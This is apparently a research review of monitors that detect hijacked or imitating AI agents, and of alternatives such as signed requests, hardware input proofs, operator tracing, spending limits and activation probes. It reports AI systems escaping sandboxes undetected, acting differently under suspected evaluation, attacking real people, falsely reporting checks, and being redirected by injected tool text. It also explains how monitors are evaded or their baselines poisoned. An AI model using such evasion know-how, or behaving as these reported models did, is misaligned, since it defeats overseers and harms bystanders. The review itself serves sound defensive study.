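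Other monitors define normal differently. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) compares each step with a reference built only from successful runs. *TrajAD* (2026) trains a language model on normal runs and on abnormal runs made by altering good ones, so that the model can halt an agent before its next step. *Hodoscope* (2026) needs no examples of misbehavior. It summarizes individual actions, places similar ones together on a map, and highlights those much more common in one group of agents than in others. A human reviewer then decides whether the difference is harmful.

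### How accurate are these monitors?

Liu and Ruan's team tested TraceAegis on the hospital agent and on an agent that submits purchase requests. For each, they collected 1,300 normal runs and 300 abnormal ones. With the best language model for each agent, the monitor caught 96% of the hospital agent's abnormal runs and 93% of the purchasing agent's. The reported precision and accuracy imply that it wrongly flagged about 3% and 6% of their normal runs, respectively. With the weakest language model, it wrongly flagged about 36% of the hospital agent's normal runs.

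Half of the abnormal runs used a sequence of tools that also occurs in normal work, so they are the closest this test comes to imitation. The monitor caught 148 of the hospital agent's 150 such runs. But the researchers made these runs by slightly altering normal tasks or tool responses, and nobody tried to make the content satisfy the monitor's rules. In a separate exercise at a technology company, the monitor caught 132 of 140 abnormal sequences (94%), which doesn't measure how often it would flag the company's normal work.

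Both test agents also follow a fixed workflow. The hospital agent averages about five calls per normal run, and the purchasing agent about nine. An assistant that answers email in the morning and fixes software in the afternoon has no such workflow, so its baseline has to allow much more varied behavior.

A broader test gave worse results. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined eleven published evaluations, including TraceAegis's. In the test sets that mixed normal and abnormal runs, 16% to 86% of the runs were attacks or anomalies. Real attacks are probably far rarer, so the researchers calculated how their own monitors would perform if only 2% of runs were attacks.

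The researchers used AgentDrift, a collection of 12,536 synthetic runs in email, banking, web, coding and medical tasks. In the attacked runs, text planted in a tool's output redirected the agent toward the attacker's goal. They set each threshold to catch 80% of the attacked runs in the training data, then tested the monitors on new runs.

| What the monitor reads | Attacked runs caught | Harmless runs flagged | True alerts if 2% of runs are attacks |
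|---|---|---|---|
| Ten general measures, such as the number of calls | 80% | 28% | 5% |
| The same ten, plus how often the agent calls each tool | 77% | 19% | 8% |
| The same ten, plus the order of the tool calls | 68% | 4.5% | 24% |
| The full text of every step | 76% | 0% | At least 77% |

The low shares of true alerts come partly from the rare-event problem, but they also depend on which harmless runs the monitor checks. The monitor that counted tools flagged 12% of ordinary harmless runs and 39% of harmless runs that resembled attacks. A company whose agents often do unusual but legitimate work would get many more false alerts than one whose agents do routine jobs.

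The text monitor's near-perfect result reflects how the AgentDrift data was generated. Each category of run had its own template, and the token "2026" appeared in 74% of the normal training runs but only 5% of the attacked ones. A monitor could score very well by recognizing the templates without learning anything about what a hijacked agent does.

When Abbasi's team tested the monitors on AgentDojo, a benchmark of recorded agent runs, none of those trained on AgentDrift did better than chance, with AUCs between 0.47 and 0.52. Monitors of the same designs, trained on other tasks within AgentDojo, scored between 0.74 and 0.996, so the attacks there were detectable. The two benchmarks differ in their tools, tasks, attacks and definitions of a successful attack, and the experiment doesn't show how much each difference contributed to the failure. Iliou's mouse test, by contrast, changed only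 whose movement the forger had learned from.

Monitors can become less accurate when the tasks change, even within one collection. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) tested monitors that use tool names and a few other details of each call. Abbasi and colleagues report that the monitors' AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.64 when no task appeared in both the training and test data. The monitors had partly learned which tools go with which task.

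One monitor, Meta's AlignmentCheck, did transfer. It uses a language model to judge, from the user's request and the agent's actions so far, whether the latest action serves a goal the user didn't set. It had no training on either benchmark and scored an AUC of 0.93 on AgentDojo. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge, it flagged 88% of hijacked runs and 4% of normal ones. On AgentDrift, the same judge flagged 31% of harmless runs, so the false-alarm rate depends heavily on the setting. Meta had also evaluated the judge's instructions on AgentDojo, which may make the result there look too good.

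AlignmentCheck compares an agent's action with the user's request instead of with the agent's past behavior. A typing monitor can't make a similar comparison, because no user request determines how long a key should stay down.

### Has anyone tested these monitors against imitation?

Only one of the eleven evaluations, that of a monitor called Praetor, included attackers who adapt to the defense. Abbasi's team did not test such attackers, but they altered one property of the attacked runs that an attacker can control. Two of the three monitors they tried then went from catching most attacks to catching almost none, and the third went from catching 80% to catching 53%. The team didn't check whether the altered attacks would still have worked on the agent, so the result shows only that the monitors depended on an unreliable clue.

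Intrusion detection provides a precedent. Wagner and Soto showed in 2002 that monitors of program behavior could accept harmful activity arranged to look normal, and later researchers found the same weakness in monitors that use provenance graphs, which record how programs, files and network connections affect one another. *From Alerts to Intelligence* (2025) reported a result more favorable to the defender when it applied an existing attack of this kind to a detector that uses a language model. At the strongest setting, correct detections fell only from 15 to 14 and false alarms rose from zero to three, but nobody had designed the attack for this detector.

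The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models before their release, has run a test closer to the problem of monitoring agents. It asked models to try to escape simulated sandboxes, which restrict what an agent can reach and do, while a monitor checked their actions but not their written reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, 45% of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 in the sandbox with the weakest protection succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

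Those are shares of the attempts the models made. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its runs, so it got out unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with the safeguards turned off, so the figure doesn't apply directly to the product customers use. An escape can also go unnoticed without imitation. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions, so it may have missed the others simply because they involved few suspicious steps.

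Still, the change between models matters to anyone who relies on monitoring actions alone. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, AISI's own paper on these tests, that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

People who work on detecting AI systems that have escaped human control expect similar difficulties. In interviews for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), experts favored anomaly detection because it can flag threats nobody has seen before, but one warned that a sufficiently advanced AI could blend in with normal activity. According to the interviews, human-written descriptions of known attacks have historically worked better in ordinary cybersecurity than automatic anomaly alerts.

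### Disguised traffic to AI services

Anthropic reports the best-documented case of disguised traffic in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). The company, which sells access to its Claude models, accuses three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training their own models on Claude's outputs. This technique, called distillation, is common and legitimate, but Anthropic says these campaigns broke its terms of service and regional restrictions. It attributes more than 16 million exchanges to them, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

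| Developer | Exchanges | What the campaign sought, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and rewording of politically sensitive queries |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use and vision |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding and tool use |

This averages nearly 700 exchanges per account. Anthropic doesn't say how long the accounts were active, but if each was active for a month, that would be about 23 exchanges a day, which a busy programmer could easily exceed. A monitor that looked at one account at a time would have had little evidence to use. One network that resold access ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

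According to Anthropic, the pattern across accounts revealed the campaigns. The requests were repetitive, came in huge numbers and concentrated on a few abilities that are especially valuable for training a model. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks for careful, well-supported data analysis. One such prompt is harmless, but ordinary customers don't send tens of thousands of variations of it from hundreds of coordinated accounts. DeepSeek's accounts also had synchronized traffic and shared payment methods.

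Behavior helped show that something was wrong, but the company needed other evidence to identify the developers responsible. It used network addresses, request metadata, evidence about the infrastructure and, in some cases, other companies' observations of the same actors on their own services. It matched Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff and compared the timing of MiniMax's requests with that company's public product plans. A monitor limited to the pattern of requests would have produced much weaker evidence.

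Anthropic competes with the three developers and uses the case to argue for export controls on chips, so it has an interest in how serious the campaigns appear. It also can't know how many campaigns it missed, since someone who sent fewer or more varied requests might have escaped detection. The account doesn't include the number of legitimate customers the detectors flagged. They might have flagged a university group running a large benchmark, which also sends thousands of similar prompts aimed at one ability.

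Distillation is also unusually easy to detect from volume, because a developer needs many answers to train a model. Somebody who wants help with one harmful task might need only a few answers and could split the task into requests that each look ordinary. The distillation case shows that a company can sometimes find the pattern in millions of requests, but it provides no evidence about a task that takes ten requests from one account.

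### What actions reveal that typing does not

A hostile agent's tool calls have to move money, copy a file or change a setting, so its goal limits how well it can imitate normal activity much more than a typist's goal does. Similarly, the developers in Anthropic's case could spread their requests over more accounts, but the requests still had to draw out the abilities they wanted.

A defender can also make harmful actions stand out. *AgentShield* (2026, unrelated to the web-form detector of the same name) does this by giving an agent fake tools. It tested 48 attacks designed to evade detection, some by attackers who knew everything about the defense, and ran each attack repeatedly on four models. In total, 43 attempts manipulated one commercial model, and the system detected all of them. The other commercial model refused every attack. A system that missed one attack in fifteen would catch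 43 in a row about 5% of the time. The claim of no evasions also covers only the commercial models. But these attackers knew about the defense, unlike those in most of the tests above.

However, some harmful actions are nearly identical to normal ones. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) argues that monitors of user behavior have trouble detecting manipulated agents because the agents' actions broadly fit their assigned role. An agent that pays invoices might pay a fraudulent one with the usual tools, in the usual order and for a typical amount. Only the recipient would be wrong, and a monitor would need a record of real suppliers to detect that.

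The same problem arises when an employee uses an agent without the company's permission. The agent does what the employee asked, using the employee's own access rights, so its behavior may include nothing malicious. *Detecting Shadow AI* argues that the company should ask whether it has authorized the tool, which is a matter of identity and policy. An ordinary script can also behave the same way as such an agent, and people would soon stop trusting a detector that kept interrupting them over their scripts.

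An agent can also do harm by leaving something out, for example by reporting that it checked a contract for a missing clause when it hadn't. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* points out that an omission barely changes the shape of a run, since what remains looks like ordinary text and tool use. Language models used as judges may not solve this. In related work that the paper cites, no combination of five judges and five prompting strategies scored an AUC above 0.65 at recognizing runs that had only appeared to succeed.

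### Why an agent may be easier to imitate than a typist

A typing monitor can look for differences between a password thief's typing and the account owner's. An attacker who hijacks an agent uses the real agent, with the same software, the same model and most of the same instructions, so the attacker doesn't have to imitate its usual habits. The attacker only has to disguise the actions that the new goal requires. This is probably the most important reason not to apply biometric error rates to agents, because those rates measure how well a monitor tells different people apart.

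If the attacker runs a separate agent instead, an agent is still easier to copy than a person. Tey's volunteers had to practise for at least half an hour to imitate how someone else typed one password, and Rahman's attacker had at most 200 of the victim's keystrokes. Anyone can run a publicly available model thousands of times on the same kind of task. An average estimated from 10,000 samples is typically off by 0.01 standard deviations, a twentieth of the mismatch in the earlier hold-time example. With an error that small, a monitor would need 160,000 independent observations instead of 400 to reach the same equal error rate of 2.3%.

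This calculation assumes that the attacker can reproduce the target's working conditions. An agent inside a bank has private instructions and documents and its own set of tools, all of which affect what it does. Running the same model elsewhere therefore gives the attacker something closer to statistics on typists in general than to recordings of the victim. An attacker who can read the agent's past logs would have much better data.

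Being able to sample an agent easily helps defenders too. An operator can run its own agent thousands of times under the real instructions before deploying it, whereas a typing monitor can collect data only when its owner types. The extra runs make the baseline more precise, so an imitation has to be closer to pass. They don't help if the baseline already includes the hijacked agent's actions.

An agent's baseline also goes out of date faster than a person's. People's typing drifts over months, but an agent's behavior can change overnight when its operator installs a new model or adds a tool. *LumiMAS* (2025) tested a detector after a change to the agents it monitored. The detector caught 90% of anomalies but also flagged 27% of normal runs, and the study treats such changes as a reason to retrain the detector.

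New tools can degrade a monitor just as much. When Abbasi's team hid all the tool names from the monitor that used call order, its false-alarm rate rose from 4.5% to 74%. With about half of the names hidden, it had already lost its advantage over simpler monitors. Retraining it with some tool names hidden at random kept the false-alarm rate between 5% and 7%, however many names the team hid in the test. Its ability to rank attacks above normal runs still declined, from an AUC of 0.94 to 0.79.

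Operators could update the baseline continually instead. Cloudflare plans to do this with its next bot detector because, as Lee and Elmore explain, bots adapt within hours or even minutes. But a baseline that learns from recent activity can also learn from an attacker's activity, as the self-updating typing profiles did. The danger may be greater for agents, since an operator who has just installed a new model expects the agent's behavior to change and has less reason to question a gradual shift. None of the tests of agent monitors described here measured this kind of poisoning.

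### Do tests show how an agent normally behaves?

For a new model, an operator has to build the first baseline from tests. If the model behaves differently when its input looks like a test, that baseline will be wrong. Suppose an agent averages 10 files per task in testing, with a standard deviation of 2, and the monitor flags any task with more than 14. If file counts follow a bell curve, the monitor flags about 2% of tasks in testing. If the agent averages 13 files in real work, with the same standard deviation, the monitor will flag about 31% of normal tasks. If the agent averages only 7, a hijacked agent could open seven extra files on a typical task without being flagged.

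Recent models often suspect that they are being tested. In 96% of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, 凤凰网科技 reports. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. OpenAI found that its agents wrote much less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching, which is direct evidence that what a monitor would see can change. But the change was in written reasoning, and a baseline of tool calls might be unaffected.

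A model can also suspect it is being tested without acting on the suspicion. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2, a document on the model's testing and safety, comes closer to measuring whether suspicion affects behavior. The LessWrong user cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, describes its method, which uses tools that read the model's internal activity. In 43% of audit transcripts, the readings connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. As cheema points out, the card gives little indication of how the choices changed or by how much. An operator would need that information to correct a baseline.

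The suspicion can also be mistaken. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, an earlier model, Mythos 5, attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

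So a model that says it is in a simulation might do the same thing if it believed the situation was real. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behavior in tests as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. For the same reason, AISI's 96% doesn't mean 96% of the test runs are useless as a baseline.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says that developers cannot yet guarantee that agents will always behave as intended, so operators can't assume that an agent will behave in use as it did in tests. They can compare test logs with logs from the first weeks of real work and rebuild the baseline if the two differ. But during those weeks the monitor has only the test data, and if someone has already hijacked the agent, the new baseline will include the attacker's actions.

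## Which checks still work when behavior can be copied?

Limits on what an agent can do hold up best, because they work the same way whoever is acting. Some other checks still work against imitation because they rely on something harder to copy than behavior, such as a secret key or the logs of the company that runs the model. But they usually verify something narrower than what an operator cares about.

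### Signed requests

Web Bot Auth is a proposed standard that lets agents identify themselves to websites. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes the current draft. An agent's provider creates a pair of matching keys, keeps one private and publishes the other at a web address it controls. With each request, the agent uses the private key to sign several details, including the site's name, the public key's address, and the signature's creation and expiry times. The site checks the signature with the public key, which it gets from that address or from a saved copy, and then decides how to treat the visitor. Akamai, for example, lets its customers allow, challenge, delay or block a verified bot.

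A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed the details it covers. Imitating the agent's clicks doesn't help anyone forge a signature, but someone who steals one may be able to reuse it. If it covers only the site's name, it works for every page on that site until it expires, and the draft recommends a lifetime of at most 24 hours. Agents can reduce the risk by also signing the page's address and using shorter lifetimes. If someone steals the private key, the provider can only withdraw the public key and wait for websites to update their saved copies.

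The signature also reveals little about what the agent is doing. A hijacked agent would sign its requests as before, and Xu and Li point out that a simple script can use an identity meant for an AI agent. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for websites to set terms for agents, notes that Web Bot Auth still has no format for stating what a user has authorized an agent to do.

Dishonest agents can decline to sign their requests, and so far, most honest ones don't sign either. Of the 30 agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. Six looked like ordinary visitors because they used names like Chrome's and connected from home or local network addresses. Meunier and Major intend their draft for honest agents that want sites to recognize them, and they warn that a missing signature isn't evidence of whether a visitor is a person or a bot.

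More agents may sign their requests if signing gets them easier access. According to Lee and Elmore, Cloudflare verifies bots that declare themselves honestly and revokes the verified status of bots that abuse it. But signing also makes agents easier to track, and a key tied to one person would let websites follow that person. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a system that lets a site authorize agents and limit their requests without learning which sender made a given request.

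### Proof that someone used a device

Hardware can also provide evidence that input came from a physical keyboard or mouse. *Not-a-Bot* (Gummadi, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2009) develops this idea to stop malware from sending spam and other unwanted traffic from people's computers. The system uses a small trusted program that runs outside the operating system, where malware can't easily alter it. A security chip gives this program a signing key only if its code is intact when the computer starts.

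When the user sends an email, the mail program requests a certificate from the trusted program. The trusted program issues one only if it has just detected a key press or click, typically within the last second. The certificate includes a digest of the message, so nobody can attach it to a different message. The receiving server checks the signature and the digest, and confirms that the certificate hasn't been used before.

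The researchers tested the system on a month of keyboard and mouse activity from 328 volunteers at Intel, combined with recordings of spam and bot traffic. They assumed that malware would take as many certificates as the system allowed. Even so, the system cut the amount of spam that got past an ordinary filter by more than 92%. It also gave lower priority to 89% of bots' web requests and caught 87% of fraudulent clicks on ads, without penalizing any human activity in the data.

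These figures measure volume, which matters most for spam. Malware can still get up to one certificate a second while the owner is typing or clicking, or 3,600 in an hour of steady use. That limit slows down a spammer who wants to send tens of thousands of messages, but it would hinder an AI agent less, since booking a flight might take only thirty clicks.

The design was also meant for computers whose owners might be careless but wouldn't tamper with the hardware. But the person running an AI agent often owns the computer. USB devices that imitate keyboards, like those Lotto's team wanted to detect, are also physical devices. A certificate therefore proves only that a device produced the input, not who used the device or why.

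*OAMAC* (2026) notes that Linux doesn't reliably tell its security software whether input came from a physical or a virtual device. *Witnessd* (2026) accepts a keystroke only if it appears both in the events that applications receive and in those from the keyboard itself, within 50 ms of each other. An attacker who controls the core of the operating system could defeat this comparison, so Witnessd also uses a security chip where one is available.

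heise online's *Instead of picture puzzles* reports that in April 2026 Google introduced a check in which visitors scan a QR code with their phone instead of solving a puzzle. According to VPNCentral's *Google reCAPTCHA QR Checks Could Lock Out De-Googled Android Users*, Android phones need a recent version of Google's own software to pass, so people who have removed it could fail.

Mozilla (2026), the maker of Firefox, objects that such checks let manufacturers control which devices and software people can use on the web. It acknowledges that Apple's device-based tokens, introduced in 2022, protect privacy in one important way, because websites can't use them to link a person's visits. But the tokens still require the manufacturer to have ultimate control of the device.

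### Challenges and records that have to agree

An unpredictable challenge makes a prepared imitation less useful because the visitor doesn't know in advance what to do. CAPTCHAs were meant to pose such challenges, but *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) cites tests of seven solving services and six agents in which these defenses were broadly ineffective. It also cites a solver that recovered within months of each new defense. Agents did fail, however, when a test required both a realistic interface and a valid record of actions.

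Cloudflare also plans to make its responses to suspected bots unpredictable. Lee and Elmore explain that if a site always blocks suspected bots, a bot's developer can easily test what triggers the block. The site could instead choose at random whether to block, challenge or allow each suspected request. If the three responses are equally likely, a suspected bot has about a 4% chance of being allowed three times in a row, so a developer would need several successes in a row to be fairly sure that a bot had escaped suspicion. But the site would let in a third of the requests it suspected, and Cloudflare hasn't published results for this method.

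A website can also check whether different records of the same visit agree. Network settings, request headers, browser properties and mouse activity all depend on the visitor's computer and software, so an imitator has to make each record realistic and keep them consistent with one another.

Suppose that half of a site's human visitors use Macs and half use Windows, and that each system has its own network setting. An imitator might copy both proportions exactly but choose the system and the setting independently. Each value would look normal on its own, but half of the imitator's visits would have a combination that no real visitor has. A monitor that flagged only those combinations would catch that half and produce no false alarms.

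Kang and colleagues found contradictions like these in agents they hadn't instructed to hide. One agent's requests contained header combinations that no real browser would produce 89% of the time. In 93% of another agent's requests, two headers named different browsers. The stealth modes that Fayolle's team tested could also create rare combinations.

The experiment's perfect score is weaker evidence for combining records than it appears, because behavior alone already identified every agent and person correctly from complete sessions. Request timing alone gave an F1 score of 0.85, headers alone 0.79 and network settings alone 0.74. Also, all 30 people used the researchers' laptop, so the network settings and headers may have identified the laptop rather than a human visitor.

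Kang's team argues that someone who imitates only some of the records will leave contradictions, but didn't test this. Nilforushan's results support the argument, although agents that changed both their browser and their behavior escaped detection. Consistency checks are also better at catching an agent that fakes its network and browser records than one that runs in its user's everyday browser, where those records are genuine.

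### Tracing an agent to its operator

After an attack, the victim may need to know who was running the agent. Kang's method can identify the product, such as Skyvern, but not the customer using it. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Ben Chayim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to identify the customer's account when the agent uses a model on a vendor's servers.

An authorized investigator places distinctive content where the agent will read it, notes the time, and asks the vendor to search its logs from around that time for the account whose model received the content. The simplest such content is a random code. In the researchers' tests, the search found every code that reached the model, but ordinary processing, such as summarizing a web page, sometimes removed a code before it got there.

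An operator can also remove unusual codes to avoid detection, so the investigator uses a secret combination of ordinary properties, such as the layout of a page or a speaker's writing habits. The vendor looks for sessions that contain enough of them. The table shows results with five properties. In the two rewriting columns, the operator changed the text before it reached the model, either generically or knowing all the properties the investigator might use.

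| Type of agent | Marked sessions found | After general rewriting | After targeted rewriting | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web scraping | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversation | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

The web and hacking results may somewhat overstate the detector's performance, because the marked examples were longer than the unmarked ones and gave it more text to analyze. The false-match rate for hacking is also imprecise, since it comes from only 150 sessions. In separate tests with more properties, operators who used targeted rewriting lost 28% of the names in conversations, and their hacking agent solved fewer exercises.

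The larger problem is that the method could wrongly match many innocent customers. At a stricter setting with nine properties, it found 79% of marked conversations and wrongly matched 0.2% of unmarked ones. With a million conversations active at the time, that would still be 2,000 false matches. Marking the same conversation a second time would reduce the false matches to about four if the errors were independent, but conversations that resemble the marked one would probably match both times.

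Chocron's team describes the results as a list of candidates for review, and a vendor would have to be careful about suspending an account on this evidence alone. The vendor would do the search itself, so the investigator wouldn't see unrelated customers' conversations. The method can't trace anyone who runs a model on their own computers.

This kind of tracing would have been useful in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, but had no standard way to tell from the traffic that OpenAI was the source. According to Chocron and colleagues, OpenAI's role became clear only when the two companies' separate investigations connected.

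### Limits on what an agent can do

An agent without permission to export a customer list can't export it through its own account, however normal its requests look. If a company lets an agent spend at most $200 a day and someone hijacks it for ten days, the company loses at most $2,000 in payments. Both limits work even if the company doesn't notice the attack, although noticing it sooner would reduce the loss.

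Limits have to allow legitimate work, so an attacker can still do harm while staying within them. A fraudulent invoice for $150 would pass the $200 cap. A limit on each account also offers little protection if someone can open a thousand accounts, so a website needs to make new identities hard to obtain.

Mozilla's proposed system, PACT, would do this with things people already have, such as a paid subscription or a phone number. The subscription service gives the user's browser anonymous tokens. The browser can exchange a token for a credential with an allowance, and a website learns only whether the visitor is still within that allowance. An agent could use its user's credential, which would keep the user accountable for what the agent did. PACT is still a design, and Porcelli objects that a subscription costs an attacker no more than it costs an ordinary user.

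Porcelli would instead issue tokens through the digital identity wallets that European Union countries must offer their residents. Each person would get a limited number of tokens per period, and neither the website nor the token issuer could link the tokens to the person's browsing. People could still rent out their tokens, as users of an earlier identity system called Idena did with their keys. The design also deliberately lets an agent spend its user's tokens. The tokens therefore limit how many visitors one person can appear to be, but they don't show who or what is using them.

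Before a consequential action, such as a large payment, the system can ask a person to confirm. An agent that controls the computer might be able to change what the person sees or press the button itself, so *I-HITL* (2026) requires a display the agent can't fake and an input that software can't operate, such as a button on a separate hardware device. A confirmation then shows that someone with access to the device approved the request, but not that they understood it.

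Frequent requests make approval less meaningful. Suppose an agent asks for approval 50 times a day and one request in a thousand is hostile. Its user will see about one hostile request every 20 days, among 999 harmless ones, and may by then be approving everything out of habit. For this reason, Gummadi's team decided against asking users to confirm each email. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), which proposes keeping an agent's signing key in secure hardware, also lists approval fatigue as an unsolved problem. Asking only about rare, high-stakes actions would help, but nobody has tested this approach with users yet.

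### Reading a model's internal activity

A model's operator can monitor its activations, the numbers it computes internally, as well as its actions. The simplest activation monitor is a probe, a small classifier trained on activations from labeled examples. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. A high total means that the activations resemble those from examples of, say, deception.

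Examining a model's activations could reveal things that its actions don't. If an agent knowingly pays a fraudulent invoice in the usual way, its tool calls may look normal, but its activations reflect some of the computation behind the choice. However, if an attacker has tricked the agent into thinking the invoice is genuine, its activations may contain no sign of bad intent.

Chocron's team used a probe to find the planted properties in conversations, and the 96.4% in the table shows that probes can be fairly accurate. But a writing habit is much easier to label than a hidden intention, so the figure can't be applied to deception. Anthropic already uses monitors that translate internal activity into text, but Lindsey says in its December 2026 *Interpretability team priorities update* that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

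Lack of access is the other main obstacle. A website can't see the activations of a visiting agent, and a company that uses a model through a vendor's service usually can't either. The vendor could run the monitor for its customers, but people who run a model on their own computers can leave it out.

### What these checks cost users

The behavior that helps a website recognize agents can also identify people. Kang and colleagues cite a two-year study of 150,000 people, in which users lost 78% to 85% of their anonymity within a minute of starting a new browsing session. Key timings are biometric data even when a script, like Cloudflare's, doesn't record which keys were pressed.

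People who try to avoid this tracking may get worse treatment. Mozilla says that people who use private windows, VPNs or fingerprinting protection see more CAPTCHAs and blocked pages, because these tools hide the information websites use to recognize ordinary visitors. Some websites then ask for an email address or a login, which reveals more about the person.

People who use assistive technology can also look like agents. Someone who dictates text may fill in a field without pressing any keys, and someone who navigates with a screen reader may never move the mouse. Wang's classifier treated pasted text and missing cursor trails as signs of an agent. Requiring proof of physical input could make the problem worse, since *Witnessd* would presumably reject text from dictation software. *I-HITL* points out that agents can also use the interface that assistive software uses to tap and type, so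 a website can't automatically trust input that comes through it.

A low overall error rate can hide the harm to these users. Suppose 100 of a website's 10,000 human visitors use assistive technology, and its monitor wrongly flags half of them but only 0.1% of everyone else. The monitor flags about 60 people, or 0.6% of the human visitors, and about 50 of those 60 use assistive technology. The agent studies drew their human data from too narrow a range of people to show how often this would happen.

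A website can reduce the harm by responding less severely. Gummadi's system gave lower priority to web requests without a certificate instead of rejecting them, so people without the right hardware could still use a busy site, but more slowly. A site can also let anyone it flags get in another way, such as by logging in to an account, though an agent with its user's password could do the same.
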